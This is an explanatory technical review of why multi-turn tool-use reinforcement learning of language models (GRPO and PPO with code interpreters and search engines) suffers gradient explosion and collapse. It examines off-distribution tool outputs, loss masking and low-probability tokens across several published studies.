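# Gradient explosion caused by off-distribution tool outputs in multi-turn tool-use reinforcement learning

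## How a model is trained to reason with tools over several turns

Gradient explosion is one way training can fail when a language model learns to use a code interpreter or a search engine through reinforcement learning. At first, the share of correct answers rises. Then the gradient norm, which measures how strongly one batch of data pushes the model's parameters to change, rises sharply. The reward falls and the model starts to write nonsense. In *On Group Relative Policy Optimization Collapse in Agent Search*, Deng, Li and colleagues (2025) trained four versions of the open Qwen2.5 model to answer questions with a search engine, and all their standard runs collapsed within 300 updates.

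One explanation for gradient explosion is that the model has to continue from tool output that it would hardly ever have written itself. Evaluating this explanation requires knowing what a multi-turn tool-use run contains and how training uses the reward to update the model.

### One problem in five turns

In tool-integrated reasoning, a model solves a problem by alternating between writing text and calling a tool. In *SimpleTIR*, Xue, Zheng and colleagues (2025) give a complete example from a 7-billion-parameter model they trained. The problem is about a tetrahedron in which opposite edges are equal, and the three pairs have edges of length √41, √80 and √89. A point inside is the same distance from all four faces. This distance is m√n/p in lowest terms, and the model has to find m + n + p.

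The model first writes that the distance is the radius of the inscribed sphere, which equals three times the volume divided by the surface area. It sets up a determinant that gives the volume from the edge lengths, writes a short Python program to evaluate it, and stops. The interpreter returns "Volume V: 160/3". In its second turn, the model writes a program to compute the areas of the four faces. The interpreter returns nested square roots, interrupted in the middle by a notice that the content exceeded 512 characters. The model writes that the expressions need simplifying and produces a third program, which gives the radius as 20√21/63. A fourth program adds 20, 21 and 63. In the fifth turn, the model boxes 104 as its final answer.

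The whole record, from the question to the boxed answer, is called a trajectory. A checking program compares the boxed number with the known answer and, in the simplest scheme, gives a reward of 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. Earlier steps, such as the correct volume and the clumsy second program, earn no reward of their own.

| Stretch of the trajectory | Who wrote it | Counts in the loss |
|---|---|---|
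| The question | The dataset | No |
| Turn 1: formula for the radius, program for the volume | The policy | Yes |
| The volume, 160/3 | The interpreter | No |
| Turn 2: program for the four areas | The policy | Yes |
| Nested square roots with a truncation notice | The interpreter | No |
| Turn 3: comment, simplified program | The policy | Yes |
| The radius, 20√21/63 | The interpreter | No |
| Turn 4: program for the sum | The policy | Yes |
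| The sum, 104 | The interpreter | No |
| Turn 5: boxed answer | The policy | Yes |

The model under training is usually called the policy, and is treated as a probability distribution over the next token (a word or a piece of one). In *ReTool* (Feng, Huang and colleagues, 2025), generation pauses as soon as the policy writes the marker that closes a block of code. The software runs the code in a sandbox, an environment sealed off from the rest of the machine, and inserts the result or the error message into the text. The policy then continues from there. Xue and colleagues always stop generation at the end of a complete code block, because a model left to continue may make up the output.

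Search works the same way. In *Search-R1* (Jin, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), the policy writes its query between two markers, and the software appends three passages from a 2018 copy of Wikipedia. If a turn contains neither a query nor an answer, the software adds a stock sentence, written as if by the model, saying that the last action was wrong and needs rethinking.

### What "off-distribution" means

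At every position the policy computes a score, called a logit, for each token in its vocabulary. A function called softmax turns these scores into probabilities that add up to 1:

$$P(c)=\frac{e^{z_c}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Here $z_c$ is the logit of token $c$. The software samples the next token from this distribution, appends it, and repeats. The probability of a sequence is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each conditional on everything before it.

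The policy can also be used to compute the probability of each token in text from another source. Text whose tokens get very low probabilities is off-distribution for that policy. The model's own prose mostly gets high probabilities because sampling favours probable tokens. A Python traceback, by contrast, contains file paths and line numbers from a machine the model has no information about. Li, Zou and Liu (2025), in *ToRL*, kept only the last line of their sandbox's error messages because the full messages contained so much irrelevant path information. In one of their examples, the policy's program for evaluating a polynomial crashed and returned only "TypeError: 'int' object is not subscriptable". The policy then wrote a corrected program and got the answer. A retrieved passage differs from the model's own prose in other ways, since it is written in the style of an encyclopaedia, contains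 names and dates the policy could not have predicted, and may be about the wrong subject.

Xue and colleagues checked one trajectory token by token and found tokens of extremely low probability in the early tool outputs. Deng and colleagues go further and call tool feedback inherently off-distribution because it comes from outside the model. That is too sweeping, because how far off-distribution a tool output is varies from token to token and depends on what the policy has learned so far. In the tetrahedron example, the words "Volume V:" were in the policy's own print statement, so a competent policy could predict them with near certainty and only the number was in doubt. The sum of 20, 21 and 63 should also be easy to predict, while the broken-off square roots are probably harder.

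### From reward to update

Most of the runs in this literature use Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. Its predecessor, Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), trains a second network to estimate how much reward to expect. GRPO drops that network and compares several trajectories for the same question with each other. In the form that Xue and colleagues use for tools, training maximises

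$$\mathcal{J}(\theta)=\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i}\frac{1}{N_i}\sum_{t} m_{i,t}\,\min\Big(\rho_{i,t}\hat A_i,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho_{i,t},\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,\hat A_i\Big)\right]$$

The loss is the negative of this quantity. $G$ is the number of trajectories per question, and $t$ indexes the tokens of trajectory $i$. The loss mask $m_{i,t}$ is 1 for tokens the policy wrote and 0 for tokens from the tool. Dividing by $N_i$, the number of tokens the policy wrote in trajectory $i$, averages over only those tokens, so a long tool output does not reduce their weight.

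$\hat A_i$ is the advantage, which expresses how much better or worse than its group a trajectory did:

$$\hat A_i=\frac{r_i-\mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

Suppose the policy tries the tetrahedron problem eight times and gets it right twice. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) uses rewards of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, which here gives a mean of 0.25 and a standard deviation of 0.433. Each correct trajectory gets an advantage of (1 − 0.25)/0.433 = +1.73, and each wrong one gets (0 − 0.25)/0.433 = −0.58. Li and colleagues use 1 and −1 instead, which gives the same advantages because subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation cancels the difference.

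The advantages change as the policy improves. If seven of eight attempts succeed, the single failure gets an advantage of −2.65. If all eight succeed or all eight fail, every advantage is zero and the question contributes nothing. The advantage is the same for every token that the policy wrote in a trajectory. If the model had computed the radius correctly and then made a mistake in the last addition, the tokens for the determinant and the radius would have received the same −0.58 as the tokens for the mistake.

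The importance ratio $\rho_{i,t}$ is the probability of a token under the current policy divided by its probability under the policy that sampled it:

$$\rho_{i,t}=\frac{\pi_\theta(o_{i,t}\mid o_{i,<t})}{\pi_{\theta_{\text{old}}}(o_{i,t}\mid o_{i,<t})}$$

$\pi_\theta$ is the current policy, $\pi_{\theta_{\text{old}}}$ is the policy that generated the samples, and $o_{i,<t}$ is everything in the trajectory before position $t$, including the question. The ratio is needed because sampling takes a lot of compute, so trainers reuse their samples. Xue and colleagues go over each batch four times. At the first update the two policies are identical and every ratio should be 1, but after that the policies differ. *DeepSeekMath* made only one update per batch, so in principle its ratios were always 1.

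Clipping limits the effect of the drift. Xue and colleagues clip the probability ratio at 0.8 and 1.28. A token in a correct trajectory therefore stops contributing to the gradient once its probability has risen by 28 percent, and a token in a wrong trajectory stops once its probability has dropped by 20 percent. However, because the formula takes the minimum of the clipped and unclipped products, the ratio has no upper bound for tokens in wrong trajectories. If updates to other tokens raise such a token's probability from 0.001 to 0.01, its ratio is 10. With an advantage of −0.58, the unclipped product is −5.8 and the clipped one is −0.74, so the formula uses −5.8.

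To improve the objective, the training software computes its gradient, a list with one number for each model parameter, which gives the direction of steepest increase. The gradient norm is the square root of the sum of the squares of these numbers. Gradient clipping, which is unrelated to ratio clipping, caps this norm. Xue and colleagues cap it at 1, so they divide every entry of a gradient with a norm of 50 by 50 before the update. The software computes the norm before scaling the gradient, so a training curve can show a spike even in a run with a cap. Clipping shortens the step without changing its direction. If a handful of tokens produced most of the norm of 50, they still dominate the step, and clipping makes the contribution of the ordinary tokens in the batch 50 times smaller.

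The original GRPO also included a penalty on the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how far the policy has moved from a fixed reference model. Jin and colleagues kept the penalty. Li and colleagues left it out, Xue and colleagues set its weight to zero, and the more recent *Implicit Hierarchical GRPO* (2026), also on mathematics with tools, omits it too. Without the penalty, nothing in the objective pulls the policy back towards its starting point.

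### The loss mask and what it leaves in place

Without the mask, GRPO would treat the interpreter's output as if the policy had chosen it. In a correct trajectory, the update would make the policy more likely to write "20√21/63" after that program, which would train it to guess outputs. In a failed trajectory, the update would make the policy less likely to predict the interpreter's result, even though that result was accurate. Li and colleagues use the mask to keep the model from memorising particular outputs. Xue and colleagues justify it in terms of credit assignment, since the policy is responsible only for its own tokens.

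Several groups report that the mask makes training more stable, and *CoRT* (2025) reports that it markedly reduces the probability of collapse. The clearest numbers come from Jin and colleagues, who trained the same 7-billion-parameter base model with and without the mask and tested both versions on seven question-answering datasets. The masked version scored higher on all seven, averaging 0.431 compared with 0.343 for the unmasked one. They used PPO, so the comparison does not measure how much the mask helps under GRPO.

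*Don't Mask the Environment* (2026) disputes the view that a model should learn nothing from tool text. It trains models on terminal outputs as well as the agent's commands during the supervised stage before reinforcement learning. On 300 held-out trajectories, these models predict terminal outputs better, and the gain goes beyond the fixed header that opens every output. Tool outputs therefore need not stay off-distribution. Removing the mask in GRPO is a different proposal, because negative advantages can then push down the probability of the recorded text, which supervised training only raises.

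Setting $m_{i,t}$ to 0 removes a tool token's term from the sum but leaves the token in the trajectory. When the policy writes the third turn of the tetrahedron solution, the probability of each new token is conditional on the question, the first two turns and both interpreter outputs, including the truncation notice. These third-turn tokens have a mask of 1, so their terms stay in the sum, and their probabilities, ratios and gradients all depend on the masked tool outputs. Deng and colleagues note in passing that masked tokens "still influence the context" of later predictions.

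Evidence is mixed on whether a tool output makes the next turn more random. Randomness is usually measured by entropy, which is low when the policy puts nearly all its probability on one token and high when it spreads it over many. *Tool-Aware Optimization with Entropy Guidance for Efficient Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports the highest uncertainty at the tokens that follow a successful tool call. *Rethinking the Role of Entropy in Optimizing Tool-Use Behaviors* (2026) observes that good tool calls often lower entropy, and bases a reward on that. *ProCredit* (2026) separates the cases by measuring entropy over the first 120 tokens after each tool output. In its largest model, with 35 billion parameters, entropy after an error message rose early and then fell, and across models the pattern depended on size and training method. A clean result such as "Volume V: 160/3" plausibly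 makes the next turn less random, while an error message may make it more random for a while.

### Zero RL

How unfamiliar tool outputs are to a policy also depends on where training starts. Feng and colleagues begin with supervised fine-tuning, a "cold start" in which the model learns to imitate prepared solutions. They replaced the hand calculations in written solutions with code and the interpreter's results, so the model's training data already includes a good deal of interpreter output before reinforcement learning begins. Zero RL skips this stage and applies reinforcement learning directly to a base model, which has only learned to continue text. Xue and colleagues trace the approach to DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Li and colleagues also describe their runs as starting from base models, but these models had specialised in mathematics, and Xue and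 colleagues do not count the runs as Zero RL.

The argument for Zero RL is that imitation narrows what a model will try. Xue and colleagues found error correction in 38.0 percent of the correct solutions from their 32-billion-parameter model, compared with 25.8 percent of those from the cold-started ReTool. This comparison is suggestive at best, because another language model did the counting and the two systems differ in more than the cold start. A drawback of Zero RL is that the model can initially do worse with tools than without them. Before any training, access to the interpreter cut the Qwen2.5-7B base model's score on MATH500, a standard set of mathematics problems, from 51.9 to 18.0 percent.

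## Spring 2025: the first reports of collapse

Between March and June 2025, several teams published recipes for training models to search, run code or play simple games. Some of these papers contained the first reports of collapse, though it was not their main subject. The teams that reported it tried different fixes, and one named the text returned by the tool as a cause.

### Search agents collapse with the mask on

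Jin and colleagues compared GRPO with PPO on Search-R1. They trained Qwen2.5 models with 3 and 7 billion parameters, in base and instruction-tuned versions, for 500 steps. GRPO learned faster because PPO first has to train its value network, but after many steps GRPO's reward collapsed, while PPO's stayed stable. Deng and colleagues later attributed GRPO's collapse in search agents to a fall in the probability of correct responses.

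The final scores mostly don't show the collapse, because when a run diverged, Jin and colleagues scored its last stable checkpoint, saved every 100 steps. GRPO slightly beat PPO on three of the four models. It did clearly worse only on the 7-billion-parameter base model, where it averaged 0.350 compared with PPO's 0.431.

Both algorithms used the loss mask, and GRPO's penalty for moving away from the reference model also left out the retrieved tokens, so masking alone does not prevent collapse. Jin and colleagues repeated their masking test, again under PPO, on the 3-billion-parameter base model. Masking helped less than it had with 7 billion parameters. The average score was 0.303 with the mask and 0.262 without it, and the unmasked version did slightly better on two of the seven datasets.

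In a smaller experiment, Jin and colleagues varied the number of trajectories that GRPO compares for each question. Larger groups learned faster but were more likely to collapse, and the average test score fell from 0.410 with one trajectory to 0.363 with three and 0.350 with five. (With one trajectory there is nothing to compare, so the method reduces to REINFORCE, an older algorithm.) Jin and colleagues attributed the higher risk to the inherent instability of reinforcement learning, which explains little. The search engine and the number of passages were the same in all three runs, so the way the algorithm turns rewards into updates must matter as well as the retrieved text.

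In the second experiment, which used PPO, Jin and colleagues varied the number of passages per search. With five passages, the model learned fastest over the first 200 steps, but then its reward gradually declined and became less stable. With one or three, it kept improving. They suspect that the extra passages were often irrelevant and taught the model to ignore what it retrieved. The larger amount of outside text could also have made training less stable. The experiment can't separate these explanations, because adding passages changed both the amount of text and its relevance.

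### The Echo Trap

The most detailed record of a collapse comes from Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *RAGEN*. They trained an instruction-tuned Qwen2.5 model with only half a billion parameters on three toy environments:

- In Bandit, the model chooses once between two options named Dragon and Phoenix. One always pays 0.15, and the other pays 1 a quarter of the time.
- In Sokoban, it pushes a box to a target on a grid.
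- In Frozen Lake, it crosses a grid of ice where most moves slip sideways.

They also trained a 3-billion-parameter version on WebShop, a simulated online shop.

On Bandit and Sokoban, both PPO and GRPO improved at first and then collapsed, with GRPO collapsing sooner. On Frozen Lake, PPO was less stable than GRPO. Neither algorithm collapsed on WebShop.

Before training, the model playing Bandit speculated about what the names might mean, such as dragons standing for strength and phoenixes for speed. By step 150 it wrote nearly identical sentences saying it would pick Dragon, without giving a reason. Wang and colleagues call this the Echo Trap. In their account, training keeps rewarding the same phrasing until the model reuses it everywhere and stops exploring. This is almost the reverse of the tool-output explanation, because the trouble comes from the model's own text becoming too familiar.

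Wang and colleagues tracked when the warning signs appeared. The first was usually a fall in the spread of rewards among attempts at the same task. With PPO on Frozen Lake, the spread fell sharply at step 40 and the average reward collapsed at step 90, when they also reported spikes in the gradient norm. On Bandit, the spread reached its lowest point around step 70, the reward peaked at step 120, and the gradient norm spiked at step 170. They found that a run was unlikely to recover once the spikes had started. On Bandit, though, the reward had peaked 50 steps before the spikes, so the spikes may have been a result of the deterioration rather than its cause.

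Entropy was less consistent. Wang and colleagues list falling entropy as a sign of the Echo Trap, but entropy rose rapidly or erratically in their GRPO runs on Bandit and Sokoban. A model stuck on one phrase should have low entropy, so these runs may have failed in a different way.

The main remedy was to train only on tasks where rewards varied most across the model's attempts. With PPO on Frozen Lake, keeping the top 75 percent of tasks delayed collapse from step 100 to step 140, and keeping the top half prevented it. The filtering helped less with GRPO. Removing the penalty on distance from the reference model or raising the upper clipping limit to 1.28 also delayed collapse under PPO.

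These results limit how much of the collapse can be attributed to tool output. Bandit collapsed even though it has only one turn, so the model never has to continue from anything the environment returns. WebShop didn't collapse, although it returns long pages full of product codes that no model could predict. The WebShop comparison is weak, however, because those runs used a larger model and stopped at 100 steps instead of 200. The original Sokoban collapse may be partly due to a missing mask. Wang and colleagues describe their basic method as optimising the model's text and the environment's text together. They added a mask only in a separate Sokoban experiment, where it improved performance.

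### Code and longer tasks

*Agent RL Scaling Law* (2025) introduced ZeroTIR, which applies Zero RL to general Qwen2.5 base models with a Python interpreter. The paper shows no collapsed run of its own and mentions collapse only as something seen "in some ZeroRL frameworks". At 7 billion parameters, PPO took more than 700 steps to approach its best performance, while Reinforce++, a variant of REINFORCE that trains no second network, took about 400.

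As a precaution, the ZeroTIR team discarded questions that the model answered correctly more than 80 percent or less than 20 percent of the time. This is close to Wang and colleagues' remedy, because right-or-wrong rewards vary most when about half the attempts succeed. The runs also kept a penalty on distance from the reference model and made only one policy update per batch. Any of these choices, or the small amount of tool text, could have kept training stable. More than 90 percent of the correct answers that used code ran only one program, so the model rarely had to continue from several outputs in a row.

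In *Kevin*, a project from Stanford and Cognition AI, Baronio, Marsella and colleagues (2025) trained the 32-billion-parameter model QwQ-32B to write CUDA kernels, small programs for graphics processors. The model refined each kernel over several turns, and the reward depended on whether the kernel worked and how fast it ran. Training raised the share of correct kernels from 56 to 82 percent. The output reportedly became repetitive or nonsensical around steps 35 to 40. QwQ-32B was already a reasoning model, so a difficult start from a base model can't explain the collapse.

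Moonshot AI's *Kimi-Researcher* (2025), an agent that searches the web, browses pages and runs code, has the longest trajectories of the period, with an average of 23 reasoning steps per task. Moonshot AI trained it mainly with REINFORCE and reports consistent improvement, including a rise from 8.6 to 26.9 percent on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions. To save space in the context, the software removes documents the agent no longer needs, which lets a trajectory run for more than 50 rounds. Later turns therefore also depend on less outside text. If the accumulation of outside text causes instability, this should help, though Moonshot AI didn't test that.

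### Three proposed causes

In *Towards Effective Code-Integrated Reasoning* (May 2025), Bai, Min and colleagues described three causes of instability in training with tools. In their main experiment, they used Reinforce++ to train Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a base model specialised in mathematics, on 38,000 problems with a Python interpreter. The reward was 1 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one.

The first cause is that the software can misidentify where a tool call ends. Some systems run the model's code only when the model writes a marker announcing the output. If the model finishes its program and keeps writing without the marker, the software may miss the call, or stray text may end up in the trajectory. Bai and colleagues instead ran the code as soon as the model completed a code block.

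The second is a distributional shift between the model's reasoning and the tool's feedback. Bai and colleagues argue that feedback may not resemble the way the model reasons, and so interrupts it. As the model calls the tool more often, these shifts add up, make learning less stable and raise the risk of collapse. This is an incomplete version of the later explanation. Bai and colleagues don't identify which tokens go wrong, or explain how unfamiliar text would produce a large gradient or why a run might go well for a long time before failing.

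They addressed the shift with the loss mask, which they say reduces the mismatch between the model's reasoning and the feedback. But masked tool outputs stay in the context, so if the shift causes collapse in the way they describe, masking doesn't solve most of the problem.

The third cause is a fixed limit on tool calls. Bai and colleagues argue that the model settles on a few habits that work within the limit, and that its answers become increasingly alike. They therefore started with a limit of two calls per problem and later raised it to three, then four. To encourage variety, they also dropped the penalty on distance from the reference model and raised the upper clipping bound.

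Finally, Bai and colleagues switched off the entropy bonus, a small reward that many training setups include to keep the next token uncertain. They thought the extra randomness would amplify the noise in tool feedback. With this and their earlier measures, they were trying to keep outputs from becoming either too random or too uniform.

With the complete recipe, the reward rose steadily as the limit on calls increased, and the model scored 42.3 percent on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination, compared with 37.9 percent for the ToRL model that Li and colleagues had trained. But Bai and colleagues published no ablation, a run that leaves out one measure to see what it contributes. They also showed no collapsed run and didn't measure how improbable the tool outputs were for the model. The comparison with ToRL doesn't show what masking tool output contributes, since Li and colleagues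 masked it too. All three causes are plausible conjectures, but the evidence doesn't isolate the effect of the distributional shift.

One of their training curves even counts against a simple version of this explanation. The share of programs that ran without an error rose for about 100 steps and then fell, and it fell faster as the limit on calls increased. The model was also calling the interpreter more often, so it must have been reading more and more error messages, which are probably among the least familiar tool outputs. Yet its reward kept rising. The other measures may have protected the model, but only a run without them could show that.

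In Bai and colleagues' test results, unfamiliar text and wrong answers tended to occur in the same trajectories. The trained model attempted 60 competition problems 16 times each. Wrong attempts contained an average of 2.11 programs, compared with 1.47 in correct ones. At least one program failed in 64.0 percent of the wrong attempts and 39.4 percent of the correct ones. Even if collapse followed heavy tool use, that alone wouldn't show whether the tool text or the accompanying negative rewards caused it.

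### The position by June 2025

The four most detailed reports differ in what the model had to read and in whether anyone showed a collapse:

| Work | Text returned to the model | Returned text masked | Penalty for leaving the reference model | Collapse shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jin and colleagues | Encyclopaedia passages | Yes | Yes | Yes, with GRPO |
| Wang and colleagues | Grids and shop pages; none in Bandit | Only in an added experiment | Yes at first, then removed | Yes, with PPO and GRPO |
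| *Agent RL Scaling Law* | Interpreter output | Yes | Yes | No |
| Bai and colleagues | Interpreter output | Yes | No | No |

Jin and colleagues and Wang and colleagues both show early gains in reward followed by a lasting fall. Of the four works in the table, only *RAGEN* reports gradient spikes. Repetitive output appears in both *RAGEN* and Kevin, but neither involves ordinary interpreter output or search results. Sokoban returns a grid of symbols, and Kevin gets feedback on the kernels it writes. Similar reward curves are not enough reason to treat all these failures as one phenomenon.

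By June 2025, masking was standard practice for training with interpreters and search engines. Supervised fine-tuning before reinforcement learning, as in ReTool, was another common way to stabilize training. General instruction tuning was evidently not enough, since the models that collapsed in *RAGEN* were already instruction-tuned. Fine-tuning on tool use might help more because it familiarizes the model with tool outputs. Moonshot AI argued against relying on this fine-tuning because the data is hard to produce for long tasks and ties the model to specific tool versions.

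The teams disagreed about much of the rest. Jin and colleagues kept the penalty on distance from the reference model, while Bai and colleagues removed it. Wang and colleagues used a small entropy bonus, which Bai and colleagues considered a risk. None of the four works in the table reported the probabilities that a collapsing model gave to individual tokens, which are needed to test whether tool output caused the collapse.

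## July to September 2025: the collapse traced to low-probability tokens

The SimpleTIR paper, published in September 2025, reported the token probabilities missing from the spring reports. Xue, Zheng and colleagues (2025), from Nanyang Technological University and TikTok in Singapore, had first described the problem in a web report dated July 2, where they wrote that multi-turn Zero RL consistently failed. The gradient norm exploded frequently, entropy collapsed, response lengths became irregular, and the share of responses containing code was unstable.

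They listed RAGEN, ZeroTIR, Kevin, Kimi-Researcher and an issue in the training library VeRL as reports of similar failures. The list overstates the similarity, because the ZeroTIR team showed no collapsed run and Moonshot AI reported consistent improvement for Kimi-Researcher. Baronio and colleagues did see nonsensical output from Kevin and guessed that the model had "deviated into a region of instability", but that doesn't explain what made it unstable.

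In September, Xue and colleagues proposed a cause. Their explanation is a chain of five steps:

1. The interpreter's output enters the context. Some of its tokens are off-distribution for the policy.
2. The policy has to continue from this text, and its next turn becomes more random.
3. Because the turn is more random, the policy samples more low-probability tokens.
4. In the following turn, the policy reads these tokens back along with any new tool output, and drifts further from the text it learned to write.
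5. After a few turns it writes nonsense made of extremely improbable tokens, and these produce the gradient spikes.

The fourth step makes the problem grow. Xue and colleagues write the context at the start of turn $k$ as $S_k$, the policy's text in that turn as $l_k$, and the tool's reply as $f_k$. The next context is then

$$S_{k+1}=S_k\circ(l_k,f_k)$$

where $\circ$ means joining the pieces end to end. Nothing ever leaves the context, so a strange tool output in turn 1 can affect turn 4 directly, and also through everything the policy wrote in between.

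### One turn compared with several

The main evidence is a comparison of single-turn and multi-turn training. In single-turn training, the model writes one response, which may contain a code block, and does not continue after the code runs. In multi-turn training, it reads each result and continues. Over about 800 updates, single-turn training ran smoothly and reached the higher score on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination. Multi-turn training had recurring gradient spikes, and its performance collapsed. The multi-turn model's best score in 1,000 updates was 20.8 percent, slightly below the 22.1 percent of a model trained to reason in text alone.

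The comparison shows that Zero RL on a base model isn't enough to cause the collapse. Xue and colleagues conclude that the key difference is the feedback loop, in which tool output becomes part of the next prompt. But several other things also change when a model gets more turns, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the loop.

One is length, because a longer trajectory gives the policy more chances to sample an improbable token, even if its behaviour never drifts. If very unlikely tokens together hold 0.1 percent of the probability at every position, the chance of sampling at least one is 39 percent over 500 tokens and 78 percent over 1,500.

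The reward also comes after more decisions. Xue and colleagues describe this as a second problem caused by low-probability tokens, which are more common in later turns. They argue that because all turns share one advantage, a failure at the end also punishes correct early turns and pushes the policy back towards single-turn answers. That could lower multi-turn performance even if the gradients stayed small.

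A less obvious difference arises when the model stops too early. This ends the trajectory in single-turn training, but in multi-turn training the model may have to continue from its own unfinished text, which is an unusual context even if no tool was involved.

In the example commands that Xue and colleagues released with their code, the single-turn command switches off tool use and limits prompts to 4,096 tokens, while the multi-turn command allows 16,000. If the published comparison used these settings, the two runs differed in more than the number of turns. It may have used others, since it also tracks how often each model used code.

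### Token probabilities in one trajectory

To show the drift, Xue and colleagues plotted the log probability of each token in one four-turn trajectory. The axis runs from 0, which means certainty, down to −10, which is a probability of about 1 in 22,000 if the logarithms are natural.

| Turn | Tool call | Probabilities of the policy's own tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | High |
| 2 | Yes | Some low-probability segments |
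| 3 | No | Some low-probability segments |
| 4 | Collapsed response | Extremely low; the text is nonsense |

The order of events fits the explanation. The first turn, which the policy writes before seeing any tool output, looks normal, and the problems start after it has read tool outputs. The tool outputs in the early turns also contain extremely improbable tokens, as the first step of the explanation requires.

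The last step of the decline is harder to attribute to the tool. The policy made no tool call in turn 3, so the interpreter returned nothing new before turn 4, yet turn 4 is by far the worst. Either the earlier outputs were still having an effect, or the policy's own odd text was enough to sustain the drift. Xue and colleagues' explanation allows for both, but the decline also fits an explanation in which the policy drifts because the problem is hard and the tool output hardly matters.

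The plot also covers only one trajectory, which ended in nonsense, so it can't show how often trajectories with equally improbable tool outputs end well. If most do, improbable tool output is at most one of several causes of the failure. A stronger test would compare many trajectories of similar length and difficulty to see whether less probable tool output predicts less probable text in the next turn.

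The September paper tracks the lowest token probability over the first 320 updates of three multi-turn runs, each with a different filter on the training data. Xue and colleagues report less extreme token probabilities and fewer gradient problems in the run with their own filter. The comparison omits the unfiltered multi-turn run and the single-turn run, so it doesn't show whether adding turns lowers token probabilities.

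### What a corrupted response looks like

Xue and colleagues also published a corrupted response, with two stretches omitted. It responds to a problem about eight circles of radius 34, each tangent to the next, with two of them touching sides AB and BC of a triangle ABC. 2,024 circles of radius 1 also fit in the same arrangement. The model has to find the radius of the triangle's inscribed circle as a fraction m/n and give m + n. The radius is 192/5, so the answer is 197.

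The model starts with tidy headings but makes a geometric error. It places the centres of the circles on a line parallel to both AB and BC, which is impossible because those sides meet at B. After the first omitted passage, it writes a program that divides 544 by 254 and converts the result, about 2.14, into an exact fraction. The interpreter returns "calculated inradius: 4822752356869193/2251799813685248". The denominator is 2 to the power of 51, which results from how computers store decimals. A policy could hardly have predicted these digits, so the result is a good example of off-distribution output.

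The model writes that the calculation seems overly complex and goes back to describing the circles in words. It writes no further program and gives no answer. Xue and colleagues use the term "void turn" for a turn with neither a complete code block nor an answer, and their remedy is to filter out trajectories that contain one. After the second omission, the sentences stop making sense. The model writes "verifying circles top-height Even scan: If each arrangement euclidean" and later "sum ratio sorts in idlegate ration".

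Xue and colleagues use the example to illustrate how unfamiliar tool feedback and accumulating errors lead to collapsed text. The sequence fits that explanation, since a strange fraction is followed by a turn without code and then nonsense. But the model's language had begun to deteriorate before the fraction appeared. Just above the program, the model writes that the height "should include this detailed intermediary", and one of its code comments is barely intelligible. The omitted stretch may contain an earlier tool output that triggered this. If it doesn't, the deterioration began without one. The fraction came from the model's bad geometry, so the model's confusion may have caused both the fraction and the odd text that followed.

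The example also came from SimpleTIR-7B, which Xue and colleagues had trained successfully with their filter, answering a test problem rather than from a collapsing run. A model can therefore still sometimes write this way after stable training. The paper gives no token probabilities for the response.

### Randomness and low probability

The second and third steps of the chain treat a more random turn and a turn with low-probability tokens as nearly the same thing. They are related. If $P$ is the policy's distribution over the next token and $H(P)$ its entropy, then

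$$\mathbb{E}_{c\sim P}\left[-\log P(c)\right]=H(P)$$

The left side is the average surprise of a sampled token, so when entropy rises, the policy samples less probable tokens on average. Xue and colleagues sampled at temperature 1, which neither sharpens nor flattens this distribution.

Higher entropy doesn't imply that a policy samples extremely improbable tokens. A policy choosing among ten equally likely words has an entropy of 2.3, measured with natural logarithms, and gives each word a probability of 0.1. If it instead puts 99.99 percent on one word, its entropy is about 0.001, but any other token it samples has a probability of at most 0.0001. Only the second policy can sample the extremely improbable tokens that Xue and colleagues blame for the collapse.

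In July 2025, *Agentic Reinforced Policy Optimization* provided independent evidence for the second step. It measured entropy in two kinds of agent, one that used a search engine for knowledge questions and one that used a Python interpreter for calculations. Entropy rose sharply in the first 10 to 50 tokens after each tool call, and it rose more after search results than after program output. The paper attributes the rise to a distributional shift between the tool output and the model's own reasoning.

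This supports the claim that tool output makes the next few words less predictable, but it doesn't show that the effect lasts. Unpredictability could rise over 10 to 50 tokens because the agent has just learned something and has a real choice between several reasonable next moves. For Xue and colleagues' explanation to hold, some of the disturbance has to persist into later turns and grow.

Later measurements suggest that entropy doesn't always grow with the number of tool calls. *AlphaDiana* (2026) measured the entropy of Gemma-4-31B-IT's trajectories on the MMMU-Pro question set and found that the pattern depended on the harness, the software that connects the model to its tools. With the OpenClaw harness, entropy was highest at one tool call and fell as the number of calls increased, in both correct and wrong attempts. With the OpenCode harness, entropy in wrong attempts rose to a peak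 near four calls, which looks more like the proposed drift, but at six or more calls, correct attempts had higher entropy than wrong ones.

These results are evidence against a general law of drift, but they do not directly contradict the SimpleTIR diagnosis. Gemma-4-31B-IT is an instruction-tuned model, not a base model, and *AlphaDiana* computed entropy from only the most probable candidates at each position, which leaves out the very improbable tokens.

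The scores of untrained base models are a rougher measure of how disruptive tool use is. Using the interpreter greatly lowered the 7-billion-parameter model's score on MATH500. Xue and colleagues report a smaller drop for the 32-billion-parameter model, from 43.1 to 37.0 percent, and a rise from 4.2 to 7.1 percent on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination. A larger model may cope better with tool output, or may just be better at following the instructions for writing code.

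### How the diagnosis changed

The July report describes entropy collapse, in which a policy becomes too certain and its outputs too uniform, whereas the September paper describes turns that become highly random. Both can be true, because average entropy could fall across a batch while a few trajectories become more random, or a very confident policy could occasionally sample a token to which it assigns almost no probability. The September plots don't help to decide between these possibilities, because they show test scores, gradient norms, response lengths and code use for the two kinds of training, but not entropy.

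In the project's README, where the technical paper is listed as still in preparation, Xue and colleagues already attribute the instability to two elements of the later diagnosis, "distributional drift from external tool outputs" and errors that compound over several turns. Low-probability tokens, which connect the drift to the gradient, are central to the September paper and to their abstract for a NeurIPS workshop on multi-turn interactions, which has the same wording.

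In another NeurIPS abstract, Xue and colleagues blame "harmful negative samples" that result from drift and compounding errors. A negative sample is a trajectory with a negative advantage. The September paper uses the same phrase in its conclusion, so the abstract differs in emphasis but gives the same diagnosis.

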